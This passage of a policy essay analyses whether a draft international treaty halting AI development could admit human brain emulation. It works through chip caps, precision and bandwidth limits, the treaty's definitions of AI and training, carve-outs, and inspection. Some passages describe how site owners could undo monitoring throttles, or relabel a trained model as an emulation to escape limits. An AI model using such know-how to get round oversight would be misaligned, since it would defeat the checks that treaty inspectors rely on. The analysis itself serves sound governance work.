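If an emulated researcher ran 10 times slower than real time, working with them would be like emailing someone who replies promptly. They would do five years of work in 50 years, which might be worth having if they were exceptionally able. But that would be of little help to people who want emulations to solve alignment before the halt ends. If the emulation ran 100 or more times slower, it could hardly do research at all.

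Running more copies could make up for some of the lost speed. Ten copies, each running ten times slower than real time, can do as much work as one copy in real time if researchers can divide the task among them. But a long chain of reasoning, in which each step depends on the last, would still take ten times as long. Each copy would also need its own memory for the synapses that its experiences change, so ten copies would need nearly ten times the hardware.

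Slow emulations would be most useful for testing whether emulation works. A few simulated minutes might show whether the model recognises a face or recalls a childhood address, and at 1,000 times slower than real time, each minute would take most of a day. Testing whether it forms lasting memories would be harder. Zenke and Gerstner note that experimenters often follow living tissue for 24 hours or more to see whether a memory has stabilised, and simulating 24 hours at that speed would take nearly three years. Researchers could do much of this work in smaller brains first. Schöfmann and colleagues point out that four IPUs, running the microcircuit at 22.7 times real time, can simulate a full day in about an hour.

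Running an emulation more slowly reduces the arithmetic and traffic it needs each second, but not the number of synapses it has to store. Since memory sets the requirement of 5,000 to 31,000 H100s in the worked example, running at a tenth of the speed would barely reduce that number as long as the synapses stay in the GPUs' own memory. They could instead be kept in ordinary server memory, which is cheaper but much slower to reach, at roughly 64 gigabytes per second for each H100. With 8 bytes to fetch for each synaptic event, 16 H100s would run the cortex-sized network about 4,000 times slower than real time, so the emulated person would live for less than five days during a 50-year halt (own arithmetic). This assumes that the servers holding the memory do not count under the treaty.

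## Whether a limit can exclude training and admit emulation

A treaty could allow an emulation in two ways. Drafters could set a hard cap above the number of chips an emulation needs and below the number a forbidden training run needs. Or they could let inspectors approve sites of any size, and approval would then depend largely on how the inspectors' rules define AI.

### Looking for a separating number

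The obvious test case is the network of 20 billion point neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, which fills the memory of 5,000 to 31,000 H100s. An owner could also use these chips to train AI. The table shows how fast the training would run if each H100 performed 990 trillion useful operations per second, the rate Scher and colleagues assume for training (own arithmetic, rounded).

| What the site can hold | H100s | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Largest run in 100 days | Largest run in two years |
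|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network, with synapses generated on demand | 1,200 | 10 days | 1 × 10²⁵ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
| The network, at 4 bytes per synapse | 5,000 | 2.3 days | 4 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| JUPITER's projected network | 24,000 | 12 hours | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| The network, at 25 bytes per synapse | 31,000 | 9 hours | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A whole human cortex, highest estimate | 109,000 | 2.6 hours | 9 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁷ |

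A site of JUPITER's size would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in half a day and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 50 days. Whether any cap can block training while allowing simulation therefore depends on which training run the treaty is meant to stop, and how quickly.

A cap just under 58,000 H100s would prevent anyone from repeating Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP within 100 days, and every version of the 20-billion-neuron network fits under it. To prevent the same run from being completed within two years, the cap has to drop to 8,000, and the network then fits only if the software stores each synapse in about 6 bytes.

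A cap low enough to prevent training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP would also exclude the network. To prevent such a run from finishing within 100 days, the cap must be below 120 H100s, and the leanest version of the network with stored synapses needs about 40 times as many. If the cap must prevent the run from finishing within two years, the network needs over 300 times as many H100s as the cap allows. A cap that prevents runs from finishing within 100 days can admit the network's 5,000 H100s only if the runs are larger than about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (own arithmetic). Claude 3 Opus took less than half that much computation, so a government that wanted to prevent another model of that size could not also admit the network.

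A cap just under 58,000 chips would do little to halt AI. A site at the limit could perform 10²⁴ operations in under five hours and repeat DeepSeek-R1's training in less than a day (own arithmetic). Owners could also link two such sites and finish larger runs in half the time. The cap makes sense only to someone who thinks that any training run smaller than the largest so far is safe, and Scher and colleagues do not think that.

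### How long the gap would last

Even this generous cap would not separate training from emulation for long, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to match Grok 4 and the treaty body would have to keep lowering the cap. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the cap would fall from 58,000 to 31,000 H100s in about seven months and to 5,000 in a little over two years. If they improved tenfold a year, it would reach those levels in about three months and thirteen months (own arithmetic).

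Better simulation software would help less. If programmers cut memory use to 2 bytes per synapse, near the theoretical minimum for a cortex with mostly local wiring, the network would need 2,700 H100s. At threefold progress, the network would then stay under the cap for only about half a year longer (own arithmetic).

A research ban could make these times much longer. If it held algorithmic progress to 10 percent a year, the cap would stay above 31,000 for six to seven years and above 5,000 for about 26 years (own arithmetic). But nobody expects to have a human emulation ready to run within a few years, and the roadmap gave even odds of one by 2064. A gap that closes before an emulation is ready would not help emulation, although neuroscientists could run simpler networks in the meantime.

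The cap of 58,000 H100-equivalents would exclude emulations with more biological detail. Scaling up the mouse cortex simulation run on Fugaku gives about 110 million H100-equivalents for a human cortex in real time, or 420,000 if the program could use the chips at full speed. These figures are about 1,900 and 7 times the cap (own arithmetic). A less detailed emulation would still fit with a simple learning rule, since one extra 4-byte variable at each synapse adds 5,000 H100s.

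### Limits on other quantities

A limit on the arithmetic available per unit of memory may work better than a limit on the number of chips, because it would restrict training much more than simulation. The 20-billion-neuron network needs 5,000 or more H100s to hold it in memory, but its arithmetic requires only 3 to 11 H100-equivalents, less than the 16 that anyone could keep undeclared. Training needs far more arithmetic relative to its memory.

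An H100 can perform about 12,400 billion operations per second for each gigabyte of its memory. The network needs between 7.5 and 28 billion for each gigabyte, if its synapses take 4 bytes each. The K computer had 8 billion (own arithmetic). A modern machine with K's ratio of computing speed to memory size, but faster memory, would simulate brains well and train language models very poorly.

A limit of 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for a whole site, with no limit on memory, would in theory be high enough to run the network. A training run at the full permitted rate would still take about 19 months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (own arithmetic). In practice, the limit may be too low for the network, because CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and may have run much slower than real time.

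Article VII of the draft already lets the treaty's technical body restrict how fast chips calculate, how fast they read their memory, how quickly they exchange data and how many bits they use for each number. Scher and colleagues included these powers to help inspectors tell permitted uses from prohibited training. The restrictions would differ greatly in their effect on a brain simulation.

Restricting precision looks the most promising. AI developers train with 16-bit or shorter numbers, while brain simulators usually use 32-bit ones. If inspectors disabled an H100's matrix circuits and left only its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, its peak speed would fall to about 67 TFLOP/s. At 50 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days would take about 3,500 H100s instead of 120 (own arithmetic). That is much closer to the 5,000 that the least demanding network needs, though still below it.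 Restricting number length alone would not be enough, because the matrix circuits have a fast mode that accepts 32-bit numbers and rounds them.

Restricting memory speed would be much worse for a simulation. To run in real time, the simulation has to move about 8 petabytes of data per second. A site with 5,000 H100s can move roughly twice that, so it would fall behind if inspectors cut memory speed by more than about half. A site with 31,000 H100s could lose about nine tenths of its memory speed and still keep up (own arithmetic).

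Limits on the links between chips might exclude training and admit emulation, depending on how the simulated brain is wired. Scher and colleagues point out that, with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much more bandwidth than *inference*, the running of a finished model. Inspectors could therefore connect the chips with slow cables to permit inference and hinder training. Slow cables might do little harm to the emulation of a brain with mostly local wiring. If each of 5,000 chips held 4 million neurons firing five times a second, and each spike went to ten other chips, a chip would send about 6 Gbit/s. In a randomly wired network, most spikes would have to reach most chips, and each chip would receive about 2,000 Gbit/s (own arithmetic), five times the speed of the usual unrestricted 400 Gbit/s adapter.

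If inspectors routed all traffic through monitoring equipment that added a delay of 0.1 ms, a brain model that must exchange spikes every 0.1 ms could not run in real time.

An owner might undo any of these restrictions. If somebody removed the throttle at a site with 31,000 H100s, the site could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in nine hours. Chips built without matrix circuits would be safer, but the draft does not plan for them. It suggests recognising AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their matrix circuits, and it calls for inspectors to monitor the making of that memory. A simulation chip would have the memory but not the matrix circuits, so someone would have to decide whether it was an AI chip.

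A treaty could instead limit only the total computation used in training, which would let a laboratory hold as many chips as it liked. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) has as its main provision a ban of this kind on developing large AI systems. Such a limit would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would need to see what the chips were doing.

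### What a declared facility may run

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets no maximum size for a declared facility, so the fourth premise, that the limit applies to a site running an emulation, is false as far as the number of chips goes. In their commentary on Article V, they expect monitored data centres to engage in "non-AI activities or permitted AI activities like running old models". Weather forecasting would clearly count as a non-AI activity. The inspectors' stated aim under Article VII is to make sure nobody uses the chips for prohibited activities such as large training runs.

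Other provisions also favour scientific computing. The technical body must adapt its methods to how likely each cluster is to run AI, so a university supercomputer could face lighter monitoring than a former AI company's data centre. Article V calls on governments to avoid mixing AI chips with other hardware in the same facility, which could be awkward for a general-purpose supercomputer centre, but the commentary states that this is not strictly necessary.

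If the technical body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance about what a set of chips is doing, the owner has to switch them off, even if they are only running a brain simulation. The laboratory therefore has to run software that inspectors can understand. In a talk published as *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledges how hard it is to distinguish benign AI activities from dangerous ones. Inspectors would struggle to assess an unfamiliar program running on thousands of chips, even if the laboratory hid nothing.

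### Whether an emulation is AI

Article II defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, or that takes actions in the physical, social or digital world. The definition covers systems that learn from experience and has no exception for software copied from a brain. A working emulation of a human brain would meet every part of it.

Scher and colleagues adapted the definition from an American bill to protect AI whistleblowers and call it "possibly too broad". They would like to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition, which are a long way from a human mind. They kept the definition broad because, if the treaty covered only machine learning, researchers might look for another route to superintelligence. An exemption for brain-like software would allow such a route.

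A system is not illegal merely because it is AI. Article I bans artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An emulation of one person at ordinary speed falls far short of that. But Article I also bans developing superintelligence "by any means" and forbids activities that materially advance towards it. An emulation that ran thousands of times faster than its original, or in thousands of copies, might come under either clause.

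This is a problem for people who hope emulated humans will solve alignment, because they want minds that are better at the work than today's researchers. The more an enhanced emulation could achieve, the more it would resemble what Article I prohibits. One reason behind the draft is MIRI's warning of catastrophe from a superhuman AI built "using present methods". Copying a human mind is not a present method, but the ban covers every method.

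### When learning counts as training

The draft's definition of a training run may matter more for an emulation than its definition of AI. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Those parameters include the weights that govern how information spreads through a neural network. Synaptic strengths play the same role in an emulation, and they change as the emulated person learns.

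On a literal reading of the definition, an emulation that can form memories is therefore in training for as long as it runs. Scher and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and lawyers could reasonably dispute it. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity strengthens and weakens synapses by a local rule and has no overall score to improve, so it may not "optimise" anything. But the definition also mentions reinforcement learning, and brains appear to use something like it.

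If learning counted as training, the emulation would use up the draft's training allowance as it ran. The table shows how long that would take at several computing rates from estimates or measurements (own arithmetic, rounded).

| Basis for the rate | FLOP/s | Time to 10²² (approval needed) | Time to 10²⁴ (banned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion point neurons, simplest equations | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 39 days | 11 years |
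| The same, with 50 operations per neuron update | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 days | 2.9 years |
| CerebroSim's sustained speed | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 5 days | 1.3 years |
| Human-scale estimate from the 2025 emulation project | 10¹⁹ | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

The draft counts operations at their 16-bit equivalent if that gives a higher total. For a simulator that uses 32-bit numbers, this would presumably halve all these times. The first three rates also exclude the work of updating synapses as they learn.

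Crossing 10²² FLOP would bring the emulation under rules written for language models. The project would need the inspectors' approval and could use only training methods on an approved list, so somebody would have to get a model of synaptic plasticity onto the list. The technical body could also order a pause if it saw worrying abilities, and it could request copies of the model at intermediate stages, which for an emulation would be copies of somebody's mind.

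An emulation project may involve training before the emulation starts, as well as learning afterward. Researchers who build a brain model often have to estimate connection strengths that a scan cannot measure, and one way is to adjust them until the model's activity matches recordings. This is clearly a search over parameters, so the project could need approval for a training run before it had an emulation to run.

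### Who could make an exception

Article IV lets the technical body grant carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. Any member of the executive council can veto a carve-out. A carve-out can allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for smaller runs. Carve-outs cover only training, so one would help an emulation whose learning counted as training, but would not lift a research ban or permit a large cluster outside a declared facility.

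In the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, a carve-out instead needs two thirds of the council's votes, or ten if all 15 members vote (own arithmetic). No single government could block a carve-out, but a project would have to persuade many more governments. Smaller runs are also easier to get approved in that version, because a run counts as approved if the agency neither responds nor asks for more time within 30 days.

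A general exemption for emulations would be a bigger step and would probably require an amendment to the articles. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, amendments need consensus on the executive council, whose only members at first are the United States and China. Other countries may recommend amendments, which the council must consider but need not adopt. The council must also call a review conference every three years, which would be the natural place to raise the exemption.

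Drafters would have reason to hesitate before exempting emulations. Finke warns that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy the conditions for relaxing a treaty, whatever the intent behind those conditions, and they would presumably do the same with an exemption. An AI developer could train a rough brain model like any other network and call the result an emulation. To prevent this, inspectors would need a test of whether a model copies a particular brain, and no such test exists.

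The need for an exemption also depends on how long the treaty lasts. Finke's five-year agreement would almost certainly end before emulation arrived, even with the two-year extension he allows, but a halt of several decades could still be in force by then.

### Research that leads to an emulation

A laboratory that obeys every chip limit can still break the draft's research rules. Article VIII restricts AI research, in machine learning or any other approach, that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. The technical body sorts restricted research into *controlled* work, which may continue under monitoring, and *banned* work, which nobody may fund, teach, publish or host. Research for specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery, remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities.

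Scher and colleagues come closest to discussing emulation in their commentary on this article. They list other approaches, including "connectomics" and "brain-inspired AI", that the treaty might restrict if those approaches seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Connectomics, the mapping of a brain's wiring, is the first step towards an emulation. They do not propose to ban it now, nor do they mention that some of their colleagues see emulation as the way out of the halt. One of those colleagues, Nate Soares, gave feedback on earlier versions, so someone involved had probably thought of the idea, even though the treaty contains no exemption for it.

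Scher and colleagues worry that other approaches might need far fewer chips than today's AI, in which case a limit on chips would no longer protect anyone. An emulation needs thousands of chips, so it does not pose that threat by itself, but the knowledge behind it could. They note that people learn from far less data than current AI does, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms exist. Researchers who worked out how a cortex learns might find such an algorithm long before they could copy a whole person.

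The version on If Anyone Builds It is stricter. It designates research into AI approaches "beyond machine learning" as restricted from the start, with no need to show that the work leads towards superintelligence. If its governing body counted emulation as one of these approaches, all work on emulation would be controlled or banned.

### Three simulations under the draft

A randomly wired cortical network is the easiest case. It would need a declared facility because it requires 5,000 to 31,000 H100s, far more than 16. It should count as non-AI work because it performs no task, its synapses can stay fixed, and it contains nobody's memories. This classification is an inference, but someone would have to read Article II very suspiciously to reach a different one.

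Inspectors would still have to monitor the site continuously, since occasional visits cannot catch a training run that takes 9 to 56 hours. The draft provides for continuous monitoring and lets the technical body rerun declared work to check that the owner described it honestly. Rerunning a simulation of a random network is simple in principle, because the same seed produces the same wiring. But a rerun needs as many chips as the original, so inspectors would probably check short samples. Measuring how much arithmetic a program does would also help them tell simulation from training, since CerebroSim used about 1 percent of its machine's peak arithmetic, whereas a well-run training program uses a third to a half.

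A mouse emulation could be small enough to stay below the chip limit. The 2025 emulation project estimated that a mouse brain would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, the capacity of 13 to 25 H100s or 8 to 15 H200s (own arithmetic). A laboratory with H200s could therefore run the whole brain at an undeclared site. But if the neurons were as detailed as those in the Fugaku simulation, the cortex alone would need about 64,000 H100-equivalents to run in real time, and the emulation would have to run at one of the largest declared facilities in the world.

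An emulated mouse that explores a simulated maze is planning and learning, so it fits the legal definition of AI, though it is clearly not a superintelligence. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, the range of the project's estimates, it would reach 10²² FLOP in 12 days to three years of continuous learning (own arithmetic). The research rules would matter more. A government could call the work scientific discovery and leave it alone, or call it connectomics aimed at general intelligence and restrict it. Controlled research seems the most likely outcome, because emulating a mouse is a good way to learn how cortex works, which is why neuroscientists would want to do it and why a treaty body might worry about it.

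A human emulation would raise all these questions. It would need a declared facility, since the draft requires any site with 17 or more H100s to be declared. It also meets the definition of AI, and if it can learn, it may count as being in permanent training. These rules do not amount to a ban. The draft would allow a human emulation to run at ordinary speed on 30,000 H100s if its learning were exempted and the research were treated as controlled.

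Such a person would pose a new difficulty for inspectors. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. They were writing about chatbots that were not yet very good at such research. An emulated AI researcher would be good at it from the first day, and supporters of emulation want to copy such researchers. The draft calls for interviewing human researchers and monitoring their employment. Inspectors could in theory record every spike in an emulation, but nobody knows how to read a person's intentions from such a recording.

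Several of the draft's routine checks would also become hard to defend. Rerunning a declared hour of work would make a person live through that hour again. A remote switch that disables the chips would stop the person, and anything since the last saved copy would be lost. If another government became convinced that the project was a path to superintelligence, Article XII would permit sabotage or, as a last resort, an air strike on the building. The draft limits harm to civilians wherever practical, but it does not address whether a person running on the chips would count as a civilian.
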